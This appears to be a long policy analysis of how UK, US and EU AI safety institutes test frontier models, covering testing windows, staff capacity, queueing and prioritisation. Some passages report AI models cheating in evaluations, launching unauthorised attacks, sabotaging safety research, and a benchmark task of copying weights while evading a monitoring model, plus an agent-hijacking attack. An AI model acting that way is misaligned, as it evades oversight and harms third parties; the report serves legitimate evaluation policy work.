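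CAISI would share the 30 days with other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability, and Axios reports that officials from various parts of the administration will take part in the review. The May draft did not include the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, among the departments to be consulted. If the agencies run their tests at the same time, CAISI would lose little testing time. If they take turns or have to share a limited supply of tokens, CAISI's part of the month could be no longer than the one-week windows it already gets.

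The EU comes closer to setting a minimum. Developers can voluntarily sign its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code, as quoted by miclchen, describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

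The American order envisages at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that the European code recommends. Neither government institute has had that long in any of the cases in the table.

The European commitment requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and to give those evaluators adequate time, access, information and computing, according to the Future of Life Institute. Signatories can skip this if they have shown that the model is about as safe as an existing one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The evaluators don't have to be a government institute, so a company could meet the commitment without giving UK AISI or the AI Office any time to test the model before release.

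Some companies have also delayed a release voluntarily. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is an unusual and useful step for a developer of open-weight models, but it applied to only one model and did not commit Z.ai to giving outside testers two weeks with future models.

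### Why the windows are short

Developers' main objection to longer reviews is that they keep useful products from customers. OpenAI made this argument in 2026 when it delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 and gave a limited group of partners access first. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but did not want this degree of government access to become permanent. The company said the process would restrict access for developers, businesses, partners abroad, and cybersecurity professionals who could use the model to defend their systems.

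The concern about defenders is serious, because a model that helps people break into networks also helps find the weaknesses in them. But the executive order provides for early access for selected defenders, which would address much of this concern. They could start work while the government was still testing and most attackers had no access. Smaller organisations outside the selected group would still have to wait.

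Competition also makes delay harder for developers to accept. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a 30-day wait would have taken up about 40% of the interval. A company could work on its next model during the wait, so it need not release fewer models, but each one would reach customers a month later, which matters if rivals do not wait. The American framework excludes open-weight models, so their developers would not face this delay.

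A longer review could also stop the developer's own staff from using the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. OpenAI therefore got some benefit from the model during the tests. The limits on employees' access that Axios describes would reduce that benefit, so the developer would lose more from each extra day of testing. The limits might also make the model harder to steal or misuse before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

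Evaluators reply that a rushed test is of little use. AISI asks for enough time to run rigorous tests, check the results and report to the developer before deployment, and it cites its tiers as the guide to how long that takes. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. It had received versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026, ahead of the launch on 5 February. miclchen adds that Apollo's testing window was shorter than those dates suggest.

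Apollo's decision is the best evidence in these cases that a short window can harm a test, because Apollo made no formal assessment. The length of the window wasn't the only problem, since Apollo also needed new experiments for this model, and even a well-prepared tester cannot design those in advance.

Anthropic itself described the testing arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" and the testers' work as a "very rapid turnaround". *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's models now come out only a month or two apart and that outside testers get only days, which is too little. It also objects that Claude now does much of the work of evaluating Claude, with little human supervision. That makes the lack of time for outside testers more worrying, because they are supposed to catch what the developer's own process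 misses.

As a possible compromise, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version that is available sooner and similar enough to the one the public will get. It is hard to decide what counts as similar enough, since further training can add abilities or change how the model responds to dangerous requests. American officials seem to prefer testing a later version. At the August meetings, they encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios.

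Tests on a near-final model give more reliable evidence than tests on an early version, but they come when the developer is least willing to wait. A developer can allow both, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 when it gave outside testers early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. An institute could use the early version to tune its tools and look for problems, then spend the last few days repeating the most important tests on the final one.

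### Realistic times for each kind of test

Judging by the cases, testing takes somewhat longer than UK AISI planned. The ranges below cover the time from first access to a finished report and assume that the institute has already built its tests.

| Depth of test | Realistic turnaround | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests in one or a few subjects | 1 to 2 weeks | UK AISI's plan; CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 |
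| Automated tests of capabilities, safeguards and agent security | 2 to 3 weeks | CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 |
| Standard test with manual elicitation and some red teaming | 2 to 4 weeks | UK AISI's plan plus reporting; METR's tests of OpenAI models; the EU code |
| Full expert red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study | 4 to 10 weeks | UK AISI's plan plus reporting; red teaming of GPT-4o |

The last range is the least certain, since no government test with known dates was that thorough. Its lower end assumes that experts start immediately and work for three weeks, plus a week for the report. The upper end comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI's outside red teamers could examine from early March 2024 until after its launch on 13 May. They worked on several versions of the model, and nobody has published how many hours they spent.

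Even a short testing window has some value, because an institute can tell a developer about a dangerous finding well before it finishes its report. In one week, a prepared team can run its automated tests in a few subjects while experts probe the model for two or three days. If the experts find something alarming on the fifth day, the institute can warn the developer, but the developer will have to postpone the launch for the institute to find out how serious the problem is.

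## How many models can a small team test in a year?

A team of 30 technical staff could run roughly 40 light tests or four to five deep ones a year. A team of 100 could run about 120 light tests or 15 deep ones. These estimates depend on several assumptions, because neither government publishes how much labour a test takes. Developers also release models in bunches, so a team with enough capacity for the year can still fall weeks behind in a busy month.

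### The published counts

Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* on 22 December that UK AISI, which he directs, had tested "more than 30 of the world's most advanced models". The institute had been running evaluations since November 2023, so it averaged about 14 models a year.

NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI, the American institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations, but gave no starting date. That is about 16 a year since the institute's founding in November 2023, or about 24 a year since its first agreements with developers in August 2024.

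The British figure counts models and the American one counts evaluations, which could explain why these rates make CAISI look at least as productive as an institute with three times its staff. One model can have several evaluations. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for CBRN risks, hacking and harmful manipulation. An institute that tested Argon in all three areas could count one model or three evaluations. If CAISI averaged three evaluations per model, its 40 evaluations would cover about 13 models.

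Both totals also include work done after the models were released. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released from 2022 to October 2025, including some open models. The institute must have tested the oldest of these after release, because it only began testing in November 2023.

Some evaluations begin before a model's release and continue after it. OpenAI says that in July 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the released version. This could reasonably count as a pre-deployment test, a post-release test or both.

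The depth of the tests varies even more. UK AISI has two sets of more than 280 questions each on chemistry and biology, and it usually runs each task ten times. That comes to at least 5,600 answers per model, but software can collect and grade nearly all of them. Breaking a model's safeguards requires experts, and the time they need is hard to predict. The institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for two models released six months apart.

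A single automated test can also quickly produce a large count of evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026. Scale had already run it on roughly 30 models. If CAISI had done the same and counted each model as an evaluation, it could have added about 30 to its total.

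### Newer counts and true pre-deployment tests

In July 2026, DSIT's annual report for the year to March still put the official British count at "more than 30" models. The total is now higher. Posts on the UK AI Security Institute's website cover tests of six models released in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The institute also tested Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra that year. Adding these ten to Beaumont's figure gives at least 41 models by early December 2026.

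There does not seem to be a later total for CAISI. AP reported that it was still not publishing its research in November 2026, so outsiders can't compile a total as they can for the UK.

Neither institute has published a total for pre-deployment tests alone. Public sources name at least seven models that UK AISI tested before release:

- the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in 2024
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 2025
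- Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in 2026

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK institute used a pre-release version of the model. The equivalent list for CAISI has four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), plus its early look at ChatGPT Agent.

Both lists give minimum counts, probably well below the true totals. UK AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, months before the first test on its list. NIST's total of 40 includes models that were still unreleased in May 2026, some of which developers might never release. UK AISI had tested "more than 30" models by the end of 2025, and anywhere from four to all of them could have been tested before deployment. That range is too wide to be much use for planning.

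### An estimate of capacity

Since the counts say so little about capacity, it is worth estimating it from the work involved. The number of tests a team can finish in a year is the smallest of three quantities:

- the person-weeks available, divided by the person-weeks each test needs
- the computing budget, divided by the computing cost of each test
- the number of testing windows the team can run in parallel, multiplied by the number of tests that fit into each one over a year

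Each test needs staff, computing and time, so whichever is scarcest limits how many models a team can test in a year. For example, extra computing doesn't help if nobody is free to use it.

The estimate uses two kinds of test. A light test consists of automated tests in several subjects and a report. A deep test adds manual elicitation and expert red teaming.

| Assumption | Light test | Deep test | Basis |
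|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 8 person-weeks (four people for two weeks) | 60 person-weeks (ten people for six weeks) | Team sizes are guesses |
| Computing | $20,000 | $200,000 | 1,000 attempts of 10 million or 100 million tokens, at about the prices UK AISI has paid |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Within the range of realistic turnaround times |

The teams have 10, 30 and 100 technical staff, and the estimate needs four more assumptions about them:

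- **Time spent on tests.** Staff spend a quarter of their time testing particular models, close to the 26% in IFP's plan for a larger CAISI. The rest goes on building tests, research and other work.
- **Working year.** Each person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training.
- **Computing budget.** The institute has $30,000 a year for each technical employee, which is about 7% of IFP's full cost per person.
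- **Parallel windows.** The three teams can handle one, two and five models at once, and each window is usable for 48 weeks a year. These numbers are guesses.

For the team of 30, this gives 30 × 0.25 × 44 = 330 person-weeks, enough for 41 light tests. The computing budget of $900,000 would pay for 45, and two parallel windows could hold 48. Staff time is the tightest limit, so the team could run 41 light tests in a year.

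| Technical staff | Depth | Staff limit | Computing limit | Window limit | Tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Light | 14 | 15 | 24 | 14 |
| 10 | Deep | 1.8 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 30 | Light | 41 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| 30 | Deep | 5.5 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 100 | Light | 138 | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | Deep | 18 | 15 | 40 | 15 |

Each row is for a team that does only one kind of test all year. Over this range, test depth matters about as much as team size. A team of 10 doing light tests covers nearly as many models as a team of 100 doing deep ones.

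Staff and computing run out at about the same point, so adding only one of them achieves little. If the team of 30 spent half its time on tests instead of a quarter, it would have enough staff time for more than 80 light tests, but its computing budget would still cover only 45. If developers waived their charges, the team could do 5.5 deep tests a year instead of 4.5. The prices are uncertain, and the figures leave out the trial runs needed to tune the model's tools and prompts. If those runs doubled the cost, the team could afford only about two deep tests.

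The estimate is probably too high for the smallest team. A quarter of its ten people is 2.5, so it would have to take people off other work to put four on a test. Building a test also takes about as long at a small institute as at a large one, so a small team may have less than a quarter of its time left for running tests.

All published testing windows for the two institutes are much shorter than six weeks, so a team could complete the number of deep tests in the table only by finishing most of them after the models were released to the public.

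The published counts fit these estimates reasonably well. CAISI's 16 to 24 evaluations a year fall between the deep-test and light-test estimates for a team of 30. For example, three deep tests and 15 light ones would use 300 of the 330 person-weeks and the whole computing budget. UK AISI's 14 models a year are close to the limit for 100 people doing only deep tests, although it had far fewer than 100 people for part of that period. Some of its tests could still have been light, because other factors may have kept the count down. It may have counted several versions of a model as one, or spent less of its time on testing than the estimate assumes. The number of frontier models available to test was also limited.

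### Why a yearly average misleads

Suppose three important models appear each month and a team can test four. If the models appeared exactly ten days apart and each test took a quarter of a month, the team could start testing each one as soon as it appeared.

In practice, two models may appear in the same week, or one test may take three times as long as expected. The team then falls behind and can't make up for it in quiet periods, because it can't test a model it hasn't received yet.

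The simplest mathematical model of this is the M/M/1 queue. The two Ms mean that arrivals are random and the lengths of the tests vary randomly around an average. The 1 means that one team takes the models in order, one at a time. If λ is the average number of arrivals per month and μ is the number of tests the team could finish in a month of constant work, the average wait before a test starts is

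(λ/μ) / (μ − λ) months.

The top of the fraction, λ/μ, is the share of time the team is busy. The bottom is the team's spare capacity, and as that shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

If three models arrive each month (λ = 3) and the team can test four (μ = 4), the wait is 0.75 / 1 = 0.75 months, or about 23 days. If the team can test six (μ = 6), the wait is 0.5 / 3 = 0.17 months, or about 5 days. So 50% more capacity cuts the wait by more than three-quarters. The table adds two other capacities, including the 41 light tests a year estimated for 30 people.

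| Tests the team could finish per month | Share of time busy | Average wait | Chance that a model waits more than 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.44 (41 a year) | 87% | 60 days | 79% |
| 4 | 75% | 23 days | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 9 days | 38% |
| 6 | 50% | 5 days | 25% |

The team of 30 could therefore take an average of two months to start each light test, even in a year when it had capacity for 41 tests and only 36 models arrived. A government that wanted quick results would have to pay for a team that was idle, or doing other work, for much of the time. Keeping spare capacity is easier at an institute whose testers also do research, since they can put the research aside when a model arrives.

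The wait is just as sensitive to the number of releases. If releases rose by a fifth, from 3 to 3.6 a month, the average wait at μ = 4 would triple to 68 days.

These figures come from a very simplified model that treats an institute as one team, although a large institute can test several AI models at once. It also assumes that tests vary a lot in length. If every test took the same time, the average waits would be half as long, about 11 days for μ = 4 and 2.5 days for μ = 6. The 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break safeguards suggests real tests do vary a lot, but an institute can cut a test short when others are waiting.

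A bigger weakness is that a developer with a launch date won't leave its model in a queue for 23 days. It will release the model, and the institute will have missed the chance of a pre-deployment test. One can calculate this case too. If the team tests a model only when it is free at the moment of arrival, the share of models it misses is

(λ/μ) / (1 + λ/μ).

This comes to 43% with μ = 4 and 33% with μ = 6. Extra capacity lowers this figure much less than it lowers the average wait, because even a fast team is sometimes busy when a model arrives. The real figure should lie in between, since most developers could wait a few days and an institute could split its staff between two models.

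Finally, the queue model assumes that releases are independent of each other. Developers can help an institute plan by warning it of a release weeks in advance. But they also react to each other's releases, so releases are more likely to cluster than they would be by chance.

### September 2026

Seven models from five companies appeared in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta, Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Google announced Argon on 30 September but at first gave it only to selected cyber defenders.

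Even seven may be an undercount. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September, according to the card's change log. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An institute would have to decide whether each needed its own test.

If models were released at random, at an average of three a month, seven or more would come out in the same month about 3% of the time, or once every two and a half years. Releases probably cluster more often than that. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* calls Argon Google's response to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests the timing was not a coincidence.

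At the rates in the capacity estimate, a team of 100 could give all seven models a light test in about three weeks. A team of 30 would need two months, and a team of 10 would need six months. Deep tests of all seven would take the team of 100 nearly six months and the team of 30 more than a year and a half.

There is good evidence that at least one institute tested two of the seven models. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, although it didn't post about the results until 25 days after the launch. The Indian Express reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the other model, Argon.

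The US government also had access to Argon, through its voluntary pre-release testing process. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google would release the model widely only after finishing testing with American agencies and a small group of partners. This gave the agencies more time than a fixed launch date would have. CAISI's share of the work is unclear, since other agencies take part in the same process.

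It is unclear whether anyone tested the other five models. None of them had its own post on UK AISI's list by late October, but that isn't evidence that they went untested, because an institute can report privately to the developer, and the developer may mention the test only in its system card. Narayan said that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models" and named only Argon, so some of the five may have been among them. UK AISI's 17-day loss of early access that autumn probably overlapped with some of these releases, in which case spare staff would not have helped.

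American testing is even harder to check. The White House was still keeping its testing framework secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents or published assessments, the public can't tell whether CAISI tested all seven models or only one.

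A busy month can also leave an institute with a backlog for months afterward. Suppose a team that can test four models a month began September with no backlog and received seven models that month. It would have three left at the end of September. If three more arrived each month after that, the team would reduce the backlog by only one a month and would not catch up until the end of December. A team that could test six a month would have one model left at the end of September and would catch up in about ten days.

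Some of the results would be out of date by then. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, published test results for Claude Fable 5.2 on 1 December. An institute still working through its September backlog could have been finishing its report on Fable 5.1 when 5.2 was already available.

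## How do institutes choose what to test first?

UK AISI prioritises models that it expects to match or beat the best available, and severe risks that a government is well placed to study. CAISI concentrates on national security and spends part of its effort on Chinese models. Testing every model lightly and only the worrying ones in depth could save about 70% of the labour, but it would miss some dangerous models. The institutes can test an unreleased closed model only if its developer lets them.

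### Which models?

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI said it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models. It had about two dozen researchers at the time. It chose models based on how likely they were to have harmful abilities, which it estimated from the amount of computing used to train them, and on how accessible they would be. By October 2024, it was focusing on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability.

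This rule is slightly circular, because an institute has to guess how capable a model is before testing it. Training compute helps with that guess because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. AISI accepts that training compute is an imperfect guide and that using it could miss dangerous systems.

Training compute can be a misleading guide to what to test first, partly because a model can improve a great deal after training. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024, the best agent software raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best models with only basic tools. The newest models with basic tools had not matched the previous generation's best agents. Ranking the models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order, at least for software. The gap later showed signs of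 closing.

A model may therefore need another test after a major update. AISI lists several possible triggers:

- The model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release.
- The developer connects it to new tools, trains it for a particular field, lengthens the text it can take in at once or lets customers fine-tune it.
- Outsiders publish better agent software or a new way round the safeguards.

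ChatGPT Agent, which lets a model operate a computer for its user, illustrates why new tools matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in the product. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Testing the underlying model alone would probably have missed these flaws, because they depended on the product built around the model.

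But an institute that fully tested every update would soon run short of staff. In 2024, UK AISI described testing throughout a model's life as a more sophisticated approach than its own, so it was still aiming to use the triggers routinely.

CAISI tests models for some reasons that UK AISI does not list. NIST tells it to compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in them. A Chinese model can therefore be worth testing even if it is well behind the best American models, as CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be. UK AISI also tests open-weight models, but mainly to see how quickly dangerous abilities spread beyond the leading companies.

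CAISI is probably less focused on China than its published work suggests. Both assessments it published in July, after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing such work, were of Chinese models. It may have run more tests of American models, but the public seldom sees them.

The White House's voluntary framework adds a second American selection process, based only on the NSA's classified hacking test. Under the order in the Federal Register, developers can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". A model with alarming capabilities in biology but ordinary ones in hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements if the developer offered it.

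Outsiders cannot check where the threshold is because the framework is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a developer that knew the test could train a model to do badly on it. The federation's proposal largely deals with this problem by using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres already have secure premises and do not depend on AI companies for money. Outside assessment would take time and money, but it seems worthwhile when the government uses one secret number to decide which models it asks to see.

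The EU's criteria, by contrast, are public, as the law firm Cooley notes in its summary *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). As passed in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

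Developers can work out in advance whether they will cross such a threshold, but it has the same weakness as any measure based on training compute. The category determines which developers have extra legal duties but does not rank the models in it, so the AI Office, with so few evaluators, still has to decide which to examine first.

### Which risks?

UK AISI focuses on risks that the most advanced models make worse and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also favours work that a government can do better than others, and said in 2024 that it tried not to duplicate work being done elsewhere.

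Hacking and chemical and biological weapons rank high on nearly all these criteria, because they could harm many people and the state has information about them that it will not share with companies. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking and has a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In the United States, CAISI can bring in evaluators from across government and runs an interagency group of experts called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST.

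Autonomy, a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, is a testing priority mainly because a loss of control could do severe harm. Another priority is testing how hard a model's safeguards are to break, because a dangerous ability does less harm if the public can't use it.

In 2024, AISI also limited its first agenda to risks for which it had the necessary skills in-house or could find a partner with them. This is sensible, but it means past hiring influences what an institute tests. An institute that employs many hackers and no biologists will find it much easier to add another hacking test than to start testing for biological risks.

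Once the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has chosen a risk, it maps the steps by which a model could cause harm and tests the abilities those steps require. It built a benchmark of 50 tasks for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without permission. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes one task in which a model must copy another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without being caught by a language model monitoring it. AISI reports that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though it had no evidence of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously.

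Avoiding duplication is harder to defend than the other aims. Leading developers already test their own models for hacking and biological risks, so a strict rule against duplication would exclude much of what the institutes do. Institutes also have to repeat some of a company's work to check its claims. The rule makes more sense for subjects that universities and other independent groups can study without secret information or early access, provided that someone is actually studying them.

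### How priorities changed in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's May 2025 agenda lists six areas of risk: hacking, dual-use science (research that could help make weapons as well as medicines), other crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience to AI, and AI's influence over people. By then, crime had become a separate area, with tests of whether models would help with offences such as embezzlement.

Bias is not among the six, although it was one of the institute's first subjects. In an experiment that AISI described in 2024, a model gave careers advice to a teenager interested in French and history. It recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

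The institute's published tests of new models have since become narrower. Between April and September 2026, AISI published five posts with test results for named new models, and all five were about hacking. In 2024, its joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute also covered biology and software development. The focus has probably narrowed because models' hacking abilities have improved rapidly. However, results on biological weapons are more sensitive, so the institute may be doing more of that work than it publishes.

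It has also paid more attention to how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The post on GPT-6 Astra also reported how often the model launched unauthorised attacks.

CAISI's mandate directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is not exhaustive, but it omits loss of control and effects on users' mental health. UK AISI does study how AI affects people, and in 2026 it published work on chatbots that flatter users and on whether chatbots admit to being AI.

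Some other subjects get less attention than their risks might justify. In 2025, AISI acknowledged that its tests of criminal misuse used only text and one request at a time. Such tests do not cover a fraudster who clones somebody's voice or persuades a model to help over a long conversation.

Specialised biology models are another possible gap, because a rule for choosing general-purpose models will miss them. UK AISI has begun to study them, and in October 2026 it published a paper on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

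### How deeply?

UK AISI's three-tier plan is a form of staged testing, which could save labour. Suppose, for example, half of all models need the standard test and a fifth also need the deep one.

| Stage | Person-weeks per test | Share of models that need it | Average person-weeks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Standard | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Deep | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All three | 40 | | 12 |

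Staged testing takes an average of 12 person-weeks per model, compared with 40 when every model goes through all three stages. These figures are invented, and they are lower than the labour figures in the capacity estimate, but any plan will save a lot of labour if few models need the most labour-intensive stage.

The saving depends on the light test finding the models that need deep testing. If a fifth of all models need it and the light test misses a fifth of those, the test wrongly passes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of all models, or one in 25.

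Staged testing may still be better than testing each model fully. Suppose 25 models appear in a year and an institute has 300 person-weeks. With staged testing, it can cover all 25 and will miss one dangerous model on average. With full tests, it can cover only seven or eight, leaving about 17 untested, including three or four that needed a deep test. On these numbers, the light test would have to miss 70% of the dangerous models before staged testing became the worse choice.

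That comparison assumes the institute picks its seven or eight models at random. An institute that can predict which models are most dangerous would do better by testing those fully. The case for spreading effort across every model therefore weakens as the institute gets better at choosing. When a leading developer expects a large jump in ability, it makes sense for the institute to plan the deep test from the start instead of waiting for the results of the light one.

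A clean result on the light test also does not rule out danger. Out of 100 models, 46 would go on to the standard test and 54 would stop. Four of those 54 would have needed deep testing, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%, assuming the light test makes no other mistakes.

Misses make the method look more efficient, because the institute skips 38 person-weeks of further work on each missed model. This lowers the average from 12 person-weeks to about 10.5. An institute whose tests are taking less staff time should check that they still detect what they are meant to detect.

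Nobody has published a real figure for how often light tests miss what deeper tests would find. In 2024, AISI said that how far light tests could replace deeper ones was an open question. It is more pessimistic about hacking tests in its research agenda. By the time of the agenda, AISI had more than 80 automated hacking evaluations, but it says that such rapid tests often fail to find the limit of a model's abilities. It therefore also has teams of security and AI specialists probe models by hand.

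According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers initially thought that two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that users were safe. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

Institutes can reduce misses by lowering the threshold for further testing. If three-quarters of models went on to the standard test instead of half, the average would rise from 12 person-weeks to 14. If that halved the miss rate, only one model in 50 would wrongly pass, which seems worth the extra two person-weeks.

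An institute could also run the remaining tests on a few models that passed the light one. But with 13 or 14 such models a year, checking one of them would take 38 person-weeks and have only a 7% chance of finding a mistake. At one check a year, finding the first mistake would take over a decade on average. Institutes could learn faster by pooling their results.

The errors may also be less random than the example assumes. If the token limit in the light tests is too low, they could miss the same ability in every new model until somebody raises the limit.

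### Models that can slip through

A version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was about a third of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.5, also numbered as a minor release, was only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

The institute tested all of these, and no institute seems to have a documented case of skipping a minor release that was dangerous. The risk of doing so will grow if developers release more versions than the institutes can examine. Giving every version at least a light test would be a precaution that takes little staff time, at two person-weeks each in the example.

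Pre-deployment tests usually take place shortly before a model's release, but the developer's own staff may have been using it for some time by then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. An April 2025 report on Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page calls the governance of such internal use a "critical blind spot".

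A model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal hacking evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must now pass before employees use it for practical work, and another before its release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These checks are useful, but neither body includes a government institute.

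According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, which is different from having an outsider test the model. The institutes already do some relevant work. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, and UK AISI has tried to defeat the monitoring systems that companies use on their own AI agents. But if a company doesn't mention a new internal model, an institute has no obvious way to know to ask for it.

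**Models that developers withhold.** Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, that every major American frontier developer was now giving CAISI early access. It counted five companies, and Meta was not one of them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was among the seven models released in September.

UK AISI is in a harder position because its access can depend on another government as well as on the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House wanted American officials to review Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before foreign partners saw them. Anthropic and OpenAI launched these models on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release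 earlier that month, so either the policy had exceptions or the American review had finished in time for UK AISI to test the model.

If American officials always go first, the British institute will get only the time left before the launch. It had regained access by October, but The Indian Express quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any such outcome is.

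Institutes' dependence on developers for access also distorts the public record. Developers that cooperate get more scrutiny than those that refuse, so more of their models' flaws are published. Institutes test open-weight models because developers cannot withhold them, while a closed Chinese model could be more capable and still be unavailable to either institute before release.

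## Which methods save time, computing and labour?

UK AISI's optstop tool stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. It would have avoided 57% to 97% of the attempts in its main test, but would probably save less on long agent tasks. Preparing experiments in advance and testing an early version of a model save days at the end without reducing the total work. Shared software, automated grading and automated reading of transcripts save labour, but nobody seems to have measured how much, and people still have to check the results.

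### Doing the work before the model arrives

UK AISI uses "preregistration" to mean approving experiments and draft reports before it gets access to a model. In medicine and psychology, the word usually means publicly recording what researchers plan to measure, which makes it harder for them to change the question after seeing the results. UK AISI's version seems to be internal and is mainly a way to cope with short testing windows.

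An institute can save time by designing and reviewing a test before it gets the model. If that work takes three weeks and running the test takes one, an institute that starts designing when it gets the model needs four weeks, which is longer than any published window for a government test. It needs only one week if the design is already finished. Preparing early takes the same amount of labour, although later models need less if the institute can reuse the design. The preparation can be wasted if the developer doesn't give access, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

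A plan made in advance can rest on a wrong prediction about the model. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, so a report drafted on that assumption would have needed a new headline at short notice. The institute recommends giving partial credit or splitting a hard task into milestones, so that failed attempts still show how close the model came. There seems to be no published estimate of how many days preregistration saves.

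### Testing an earlier version

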